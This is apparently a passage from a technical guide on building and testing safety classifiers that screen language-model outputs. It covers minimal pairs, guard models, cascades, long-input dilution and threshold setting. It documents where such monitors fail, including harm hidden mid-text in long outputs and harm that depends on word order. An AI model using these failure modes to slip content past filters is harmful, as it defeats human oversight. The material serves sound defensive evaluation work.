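Including the request gives the classifier a new shortcut, which is to classify the request and ignore the response. Lenin and colleagues found this in the first version of HaloGuard. Of the 144,721 harmful responses in its training data, 97.8% were harmful from the first token, so the guard rarely needed the response to predict whether it was harmful.

In a test on pairs of responses to the same request, one safe and one unsafe, HaloGuard classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Random guessing would achieve 25%, and a guard that used only the request would achieve 0%, because it would give both responses the same verdict. Like the guards that ignored a swapped rule, HaloGuard received the information it needed but had apparently not learned to use it.

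The training loss explains why. Suppose a classifier ignores order and gives both members of a minimal pair the same probability p of being harmful. Its loss on the pair is

loss = −log p − log(1 − p)

An order-blind classifier's total log loss on a minimal pair is smallest when it gives both texts a probability of p = 1/2 of being harmful. The loss is then 2 log 2, or about 0.69 per text. If minimal pairs make up a share m of the training texts and the words alone determine the labels of the rest, the classifier can reduce its average loss to 0.69 · m. Learning to read order can therefore lower the average loss by at most a further 0.69 · m. If one text in 1,000 belongs to a minimal pair, that is at most 0.0007, which is too small to have much influence on training. If one text in five belongs to a minimal pair, it is at most 0.14.

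The word-swapping experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits this account. Extra training on swapped pairs greatly improved BERT but hardly helped the bag-of-words model, whose features don't record word order.

Making useful pairs takes care. In an early attempt, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding similar unsafe ones. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard began classifying whole topics as safe. In another attempt, they added matching unsafe responses, but the two responses in each pair came from different language models. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, yet the average F1 on the six benchmarks rose by only 0.16. Lenin and colleagues think the guard had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style.

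For the final version, one language model wrote both members of each pair, with similar vocabulary and length. About half of the unsafe responses started harmlessly and became harmful later. A separate judge checked the labels. The researchers trained a copy of the first guard on 106,043 of these responses, then averaged its weights with those of the original. The average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912.

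The averaging was important. In an earlier round, the guard trained on the pairs alone scored 69.1, lower than the original. Retraining from scratch on all the data gave 70.7. A developer who adds minimal pairs should therefore check that the classifier still performs well on ordinary text.

The two responses in each HaloGuard pair use similar but not identical words, so the pairs train the guard to read the response but not necessarily its order. To teach order, a developer would need pairs that differ only in arrangement, such as a recipe with the washing step in the right place and the same recipe with that step in the wrong place.

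### Language models that reason before judging

A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge a text according to written instructions, without further training. If the model writes out its reasoning first, it can list the steps of a procedure, identify who did what, and compare this with a rule. The best evidence that this helps is the benchmark of crossed rules and scenarios, where the same model scored close to chance when it answered immediately but far better when it reasoned first.

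A guard's reasoning has to come before its verdict, because a language model writes from left to right and an explanation that follows the verdict can't improve it. *RealGuard*, a 2026 paper on guards that reason, distinguishes guards that write a rationale first from guards that classify first. Another group, which includes RealGuard itself, reasons through internal activations without writing the steps out.

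Reasoning has no clear advantage on ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model, averages 80.9, which is lower than the 83.6 of Qwen3Guard-Gen, which writes only a short verdict. However, *AprielGuard*, a 2025 report on another guard model, points out that gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy. Its score therefore depends partly on the policy the tester writes. Few items in these benchmarks may require reasoning, which could also explain the result.

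General-purpose models can compete with specialised guards. *Omni-UBench*, a 2026 benchmark for guards that handle several kinds of media, combines safety, usefulness and reliability into one score. Two general-purpose models, MiMo-V2.5 (91.9) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (87.6), ranked above OmniGuard (86.0), the best specialised guard. *Omni-UBench* warns that a high score on safety alone can come from flagging too much.

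A larger model isn't always the better judge. Kramár and colleagues gave three versions of Gemini 2.5 the same instructions for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks:

| Model | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 25.50% |
| Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 14.09% |
| Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 6.71% |

Pro, the most expensive model, raised the fewest false alarms but missed about twice as many attacks as Flash. The models returned a verdict instead of a score, so the researchers couldn't correct this by moving a threshold. Eight other sets of instructions didn't improve the results significantly.

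### Judging long inputs

Flash Lite missed 11% of the short attacks and 55% of the long ones, so a model that can read a long text may still miss a short harmful passage in it. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) studied what makes such passages hard to find, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral).

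The researchers built each input by drawing harmful and harmless sentences at random from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. They numbered the sentences and asked the model for the numbers of the harmful ones. Most inputs had between 600 and 6,000 tokens, and harmful sentences made up 5% to 50% of the text. They repeated each combination of settings 128 times with different sentences.

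The share of harmful sentences strongly affected the models' performance. When the number of harmful sentences stayed the same and the number of harmless ones grew, the models found fewer of the harmful ones and made more mistakes about which sentences were harmful. The average F1 for harmful and harmless sentences was highest when about a quarter of the text was harmful. When half was harmful, the models found more of the harmful sentences but misclassified more of the harmless ones.

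In 1,500-token inputs, Llama 3 was best at finding harmful sentences in the first third and worst in the last third. An order-blind classifier can't make this kind of error. A classifier that reads order can detect harm that depends on arrangement, but its detection can also vary with position when position has nothing to do with the harm.

The models often counted the harmful sentences correctly but misidentified which ones they were. A filter that only has to flag or pass the whole text might therefore do better than these results suggest, but a correct count is of little help in removing the harmful sentences.

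Judging each sentence separately avoids dilution but causes false positives. When Llama 3 judged single sentences, it caught 98% of the toxic comments, but only 28% of the comments it flagged were toxic. This method also misses any harm that depends on how sentences relate, such as the order of two steps.

The inputs were random collections of sentences, so the results don't show how well models follow a coherent argument or procedure. The tested models are also small and no longer recent. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 6% of the attacks in prompts of about 900,000 tokens, so a more capable model can avoid much of the problem. Developers should still vary the position and share of harmful text when they compare models.

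### How cascades combine cheap and expensive classifiers

Suppose the first stage of a cascade passes on a share R₁ of the harmful items, and the second stage flags a share R₂ of the harmful items it receives. Then

total recall = R₁ · R₂

Total recall, R₁R₂, can't exceed R₁, because the second stage never receives the harmful items that the first one misses. False positive rates also multiply, so the cascade flags fewer harmless items than the first stage alone. For example, if the first stage passes on 98% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, and the second flags 95% of the harmful and 1% of the harmless items it receives, the cascade catches 93.1% of harmful items and flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

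If the first stage costs c₁ per item, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of all items, the average cost is

cost = c₁ + e · c₂

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models, the first using about a third as much compute as the second. The first model passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second model on everything. The first model accounted for more than three quarters of this. They then replaced it with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. This lowered the total to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure.

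The table compares their four systems, with the compute of the separate classifiers set to 100.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

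The final cascade uses about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute. Part of this reduction comes from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier rather than the cascade itself, since that change alone reduced compute to about a third. The differences in vulnerabilities between the last three systems are too small to rank them.

When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines the scores of both stages. A second classifier is more useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate language model's than two language models' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small language model was also more robust than combining two language models.

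Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The maximum recall then depends on the lower threshold. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, and they estimated the cost at roughly a fiftieth of running Flash on every prompt.

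If every prompt cost the same, 8% of the prompts would account for about a twelfth of the cost. Both figures could be right if the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average, or if the figures refer to different settings. The error bars were wide, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for better accuracy. Using Flash more often eventually increased the error, which suggests that the probe was more reliable than Flash when the probe's score was extreme.

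### When the first stage can ignore order

An order-blind first stage can't tell the harmful member of a minimal pair from the harmless one, but it can pass both to a second stage that reads order. In the earlier example with 500 harmful and 500 harmless outputs, an order-blind classifier alone reached at most 90% accuracy. As a first stage, it could pass on all 500 harmful outputs and the 100 harmless twins, and a good second stage could then classify all of them correctly.

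An order-blind first stage works only if it forwards every set of ingredients that could be arranged harmfully, even if almost all arrangements are harmless. It therefore screens for topic rather than harm. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses this kind of screen for biology. A fast classifier determines only whether content is related to biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines the content that is.

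A topic screen saves money if the topic is rare. For example, if a type of harm always involves specialist terms that occur in 1% of outputs, the second stage has to read only that 1%. But the second stage can't catch anything the screen misses. No second stage could have caught more than 98% of the unwanted documents in O'Brien and colleagues' test if their word list had been the first stage. A cascade that began with the mean-pooled probe that Kramár and colleagues tested would have caught less than 1% of the long attacks.

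The approach fails when harmful content is made of commonplace elements. Almost any report that names two people could become a false accusation if their roles were exchanged, and almost any recipe contains steps that would be unsafe in a different order. A first stage that forwarded all such texts would forward most outputs. If it forwarded 90%, the cascade would save at most 10% of the computation needed to run the second stage on everything. Raising the threshold would restore the saving, but harmful texts that scored below it would never reach the second stage. Pictures in which trees or buildings form a hateful word pose the same problem, since a list of their contents looks like that of any other landscape.

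For harm of this kind, the first stage itself has to be sensitive to order. Activation probes need the least compute of the candidates, but the reorderings they can detect depend on the pooling and the training data. A developer could instead run a small guard model on every response. HaloGuard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token, so it would add about 0.2 seconds of computation to a 500-token response, most of it while the protected model is still generating.

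## Testing a filter before relying on it

A filter can score well on a benchmark and still fail completely on harm that depends on how the parts of an output are arranged. A developer therefore needs an acceptance test, which is a set of cases with a pass mark chosen before the filter runs on them.

Testers have to set the pass mark before the test because it is easy to make excuses for a result just below it. The probe that Sadhu and colleagues tested needed to beat the simple baselines in at least 12 of 20 areas of regulation, and it did so in 11. An early calculation had given 13, but they then found that their program had left out the strongest baseline and that a rounding error had let one area pass. They corrected both errors and reported that the probe had failed.

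### Writing down the harmful arrangements

The test starts with a list of the arrangements that make content harmful in the product, each written as a condition a person can check. For kitchen advice, one condition could be that someone cuts raw chicken and then cuts salad on the same board without first washing the board. An entry such as "unsafe order of steps" is too vague, because two people could apply it to the same recipe and disagree.

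Harm that comes from a combination of parts needs its own entries. If the developer is unsure which kind a harm is, people can read reordered versions and say whether they are still harmful.

### Building the pairs

Each condition then needs minimal pairs, which can be written using the method from research on contrast sets. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts made small changes to items from ten existing test sets, usually to change the correct answer. In one item, an astronaut's career followed a normal path "once" NASA had picked her. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events. Each change took one to three minutes for most of the test sets, so 200 pairs would take about 3 to 10 hours, and pairs that need specialist knowledge would take longer.

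Most contrast sets change words, so a bag-of-words classifier could pass some of them. For a pair of texts to test whether a classifier uses word order, both texts must contain the same words the same number of times, which a simple program can check.

The developer shouldn't use the filter under test to choose the pairs. Gardner and colleagues warn that writing items while checking a model's answers biases the set towards that model's weaknesses. They accept testing a model on a few early items to decide which kinds of change are worth making.

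Both members of a pair also have to be plausible. "The nurse treated the patient" is more common than "The patient treated the nurse". If the harmful member were always the less common one, a filter could pass the test by flagging uncommon sentences. The harmful member should therefore be the more common one in about half of the pairs.

It can be hard to make contrast pairs both realistic and strictly matched. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes contrast pairs for every subcategory of harm that the guard covers. The harmless examples are realistic requests with an educational, journalistic, defensive or clinical purpose, rather than minimal edits of the harmful ones. These pairs are closer to real use, but they can't show whether a filter uses word order because the words themselves differ. A developer can test with both kinds of pairs and report the results separately.

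People who did not write the pairs should then label every text without knowing the intended answer, and mark any that sound unnatural. They should see the two texts in each pair separately, mixed with ordinary outputs, because seeing them together would reveal what changed. If the labelers disagree about a text, the developer should rewrite or drop the pair.

Language models are a risky substitute for these people. Sadhu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions for judging pairs in which only the rule differed. Accuracy within pairs ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, depending on the model and whether the instructions included an example.

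Editing can leave traces too. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) describes checking for them by training models to tell original texts from revised ones. If a model can do that and most of the revised texts are harmless, a filter could pass the test by recognising the editor's style. Making the harmful text the original in half of the pairs removes this shortcut.

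An image-editing model can make the second picture in a pair. *SafetyPairs* (2025) used such models to change only what made a picture unsafe, and its researchers checked more than 1,500 pairs by hand. Guard models without extra training classified these pairs less accurately than ordinary pictures. But removing a weapon changes what a picture contains, so a test of arrangement needs edits that move objects or swap their positions.

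### Scoring both members

The filter scores the two members separately, and a pair counts as correct only if the filter flags the harmful member and passes the harmless one. Let m be the share of harmful members it misses, f the share of harmless members it flags, and r the share of pairs in which it makes both errors. Then

items correct = 1 − (m + f) / 2

pairs correct = 1 − m − f + r

A strictly order-blind filter makes exactly one error in every pair, so m + f = 1 and r = 0. Whatever its threshold, it gets exactly half of the items right and none of the pairs. Random guessing also gets half of the items right, but it gets a quarter of the pairs right, so only the score for pairs distinguishes the two.

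Gardner and colleagues found large gaps between the two kinds of score in models that can use order. The table shows percentages. A whole set contains an original item and all of its changed versions, of which there are usually one or two.

| Task | Original test set | Changed items | Whole sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
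| Is a sentence true of two pictures? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

The changed items were not simply harder. On four of the ten test sets, researchers who had not written the changed items tried them, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points.

The film reviews came in pairs, so the formula applies to them. With error rates of 6.2% and 15.8%, and assuming no pair was entirely wrong, it predicts 78.0% of pairs correct, close to the measured 77.8%. The model therefore probably gave both reviews the same verdict when it failed on a pair. The comparison is approximate because the 6.2% error rate comes from the full test set.

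More ordinary training data may not close such a gap. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, a model trained on 500,000 ordinary examples to judge whether one statement follows from another scored 90.4% on ordinary test items and 64.3% on revised ones. When trained on only 8,300 examples, some of them revised, it scored 73.5% and 67.1%.

The developer should also record how often the harmful member of a pair scores higher than its twin. If it does in 98% of pairs but the filter flags both members, the filter can detect differences in order and needs a different threshold. If it scores higher in only about half of the pairs, changing the threshold won't help the filter tell the two apart.

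### How many pairs are enough

Suppose a filter gets all n pairs right. If its true failure rate on such pairs were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting the chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

At 95% confidence, a filter that scores perfectly on 200 pairs could still fail on up to about 1.5% of pairs, or one in 67.

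| Pairs tested | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 3.1% |

The pairs have to be independent. If someone made the 200 pairs by putting different names into ten sentence patterns, the filter may get all the pairs from one pattern right or all of them wrong. In the worst case, the test has only ten independent results, and the limit rises from 1.5% to 26%.

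The limit also has to be calculated separately for each type of harm. If 200 pairs are split evenly among five types, each type gets 40, and a perfect score on those 40 rules out only failure rates above about 7% for that type. A developer who needs the 1.5% limit for every type must test 200 pairs of each.

Even then, the result covers only pairs like the ones in the test. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets can show that a model fails but can't confirm that it works, since nobody can write every variation. A filter that passes is therefore only worth testing further, though failing is enough reason to reject it for that type of harm.

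### Varying position and length

A filter that classifies a short passage correctly may fail when the same passage is part of a long response. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) provides a template for testing this. The test places short harmful and harmless items at five positions in neutral Wikipedia text, from the beginning to the end, and varies the total length from 256 to 32,768 words in eight steps. The table shows the percentage of harmful items that five of the guards caught.

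| Guard | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 84 | 81 | 69 |
| PolyGuard | 92 | 87 | 50 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict setting | 88 | 80 | 33 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56 | 9 | 7 |
| WildGuard | 86 | 14 | 0 |

Average recall across all 15 guards and settings fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts. When Chen and colleagues filled the text with copies of the harmful item instead of neutral material, average recall fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution rather than length itself. Dilution also affects pooled activations.

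The item's position mattered more in longer responses. At 256 words, the guards did equally well whether the item was in the middle or at either end. At 16,384 words, their recall was about 18 percentage points lower for items in the middle than for items at the ends. They did best when the item came first, so a test that always puts it there would overstate recall.

To test arrangement, the developer should place both members of each pair at every position and length, because a filter that flags all long texts would score well on recall alone. With four lengths and five positions, 200 pairs produce 8,000 texts, but only 200 of the pairs are independent. The filler should resemble the product's real outputs, although Chen and colleagues also found large losses with conversations, code and Chinese text. The developer could also vary whether the harm is explicit or implicit, a comparison Ghorbanpour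 and Fraser made in long inputs.

Some guards stopped giving readable verdicts. At the longest length, 39.7% of WildGuard's answers were neither "safe" nor "unsafe". The developer has to decide beforehand whether the product will block or pass outputs that get an unreadable verdict, and score them accordingly.

One way to improve a filter on long texts is to cut each text into chunks, score each chunk and flag the text if any chunk is harmful. On the longest texts, chunks of 256 words raised the average F1 of six guards from 40 to 78. A refined version that chose the chunk size based on text length raised the false positive rate over all lengths from 16.9% to 29.4%. Like judging sentences one at a time, chunking also misses harm that depends on the order of distant steps. A developer who adds chunking therefore has to repeat the test with pairs whose steps are far apart.

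### Reporting results by type of harm

Overall scores can conceal poor performance on important subsets of the data, a problem medical researchers call hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) advises developers to mark such subsets in the test data, evaluate each one separately and make each large enough for a meaningful result.

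The same practice works for filters if the writers label each pair with its type of change. Gardner and colleagues labeled changes this way for arithmetic questions about a passage. The model had an F1 score of 67.5 on questions with an added reasoning step, but 47.3 when the change reordered events.

A filter's average catch rate can obscure its failure on one kind of harm. Suppose a model produces one million outputs a day, of which 100 are harmful, and in 20 of those the harm depends on how the words are arranged. The filter has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 95% of the other 80 harmful outputs but none of the 20, because it passes every output with those words, whatever their order. It therefore catches 76 of the 100 harmful outputs and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 76 / 1,076, or about 7%.

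The table compares this filter with one that also catches 95% of the 20.

| Daily result | Misses all 20 | Catches 19 of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 1,076 | 1,095 |
| Precision | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| Accuracy | 99.898% | 99.900% |
| Recall | 76% | 95% |

Accuracy and precision hardly differ between the filters. The number of flags differs by 19, less than the normal day-to-day variation of about 33. The problem does show up in recall, but calculating recall requires knowing how many harmful outputs the filter missed. A benchmark could provide an estimate, but if only 2% of its harmful items depended on arrangement, the first filter would score 93% on it.

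Checking a sample of the passed outputs by hand is also inefficient. Reviewers who read 10,000 of them would have an 18% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and they would have to read about 150,000 for a 95% chance. Testing the filter on 200 minimal pairs would reveal the failure in an afternoon, because the filter would get none of the pairs right.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold determines how many false alarms the developer accepts to catch more harm. Kramár and colleagues made this choice explicit in their work on Gemini by minimising a weighted error:

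weighted error = Σ wᵢ · eᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on one type of prompt and wᵢ is its weight. The weights were 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging a harmless question about security. Suppose a filter has these error rates at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Ordinary traffic flagged | Security questions flagged | Attacks missed | Weighted error |
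|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0% | 15% | 10% | 2.28% |
| Middle | 0.3% | 8% | 16% | 1.95% |
| High | 0.1% | 4% | 30% | 2.86% |

The middle threshold is best, with a weighted error of (50 × 0.3 + 2 × 8 + 5 × 16) / 57 = 1.95. If the weight for missed attacks were 1 instead of 5, the high threshold would be best.

Kramár and colleagues had started with a weight of 1 and raised it because their classifiers missed too many attacks. For their selected probe, the higher weight reduced the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6%. It also increased the share of ordinary short prompts flagged from 0.2% to 0.7%, and of harmless security questions flagged from 2.0% to 6.7%.

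The weight of 2 affected only the final comparison between classifiers. The data for choosing thresholds contained ordinary prompts and short attacks but no harmless security questions. A type of error can influence the threshold only if this data includes examples of it, so the data should also include minimal pairs, different from those in the acceptance test.

The weights apply to error rates, so the number of false alarms they allow for each harmful output caught depends on how common harm is. With weights of 50 and 5, a change that adds one percentage point of false alarms is worthwhile if it catches at least ten more percentage points of attacks. In the deployment example, that means allowing up to 10,000 more false alarms to catch ten more harmful outputs, or 1,000 for each. If one output in 100 were harmful, the same weights would allow only about ten for each. A developer should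 convert the weights into daily counts of false alarms and harmful outputs caught before adopting them.

### Moving a threshold to new material

A threshold that works on one kind of text can fail on another even if the filter still ranks texts well. Sadhu and colleagues tested this by fitting their probe to one area of regulation and applying it to another, for all 380 ordered pairs of areas. The mean AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 within an area to 0.943 across areas.

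The errors at a fixed threshold changed more. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate in one area gave a median rate of 7% in the others, and 26 to 31% at the 95th percentile of area pairs. At 95% recall, the average false positive rate was 27.7% within an area and 34.7% across areas. At the 95th percentile, it was 77 to 94%. The main text of the paper gives only this last range, which describes the worst few pairs of areas but could be mistaken for a typical result.

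A developer can't know in advance whether a new product will be one of the bad cases, so the threshold needs checking on harmless outputs from that product. By the 3/n rule, the developer needs about 3,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms to show at 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within about 20% of its value takes around 100,000. Developers usually have plenty of ordinary outputs, so this is easier than collecting harmful ones. The check is worth repeating when the model or its users change.

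### Matching the classifier to the harm

The table lists the simplest kind of classifier that could be adequate for each type of harm. The test in the last column determines whether a particular filter is adequate. If the classifier is part of a cascade, the whole cascade has to pass it.

| Type of harm | Simplest adequate classifier | Test it must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Telltale words or a forbidden topic | word list or bag of words | recall on new sources, and false alarms on harmless texts with the same words |
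| Harmless parts that are harmful together, in any order | order-blind classifier with a non-linear function | crossed sets of four cases, with all four right |
| Order within a few words | n-grams or a small convolutional network | minimal pairs with words absent from training |
| Exchanged roles, distant negation, quoted abuse | fine-tuned encoder or guard model | minimal pairs for each type |
| Order of steps in a procedure | guard model trained on such pairs, or a language model that reasons first | minimal pairs with many steps between the ones that matter |
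| A rule applied to a case | language model that reasons first | crossed rules and cases, with all four right |
| A short harmful passage in a long text | probe that takes the maximum of rolling means | both members of each pair at several positions and lengths |
| A response that is harmful only after certain requests | classifier that scores request and response together | the same response after a harmful and a harmless request |
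| Positions or hidden shapes in a picture | image classifier trained for the task | pictures with the same parts in different places, including messages absent from training |
| Several pictures that are harmful together | classifier that receives all the pictures at once | the same pictures in harmful and harmless sets |
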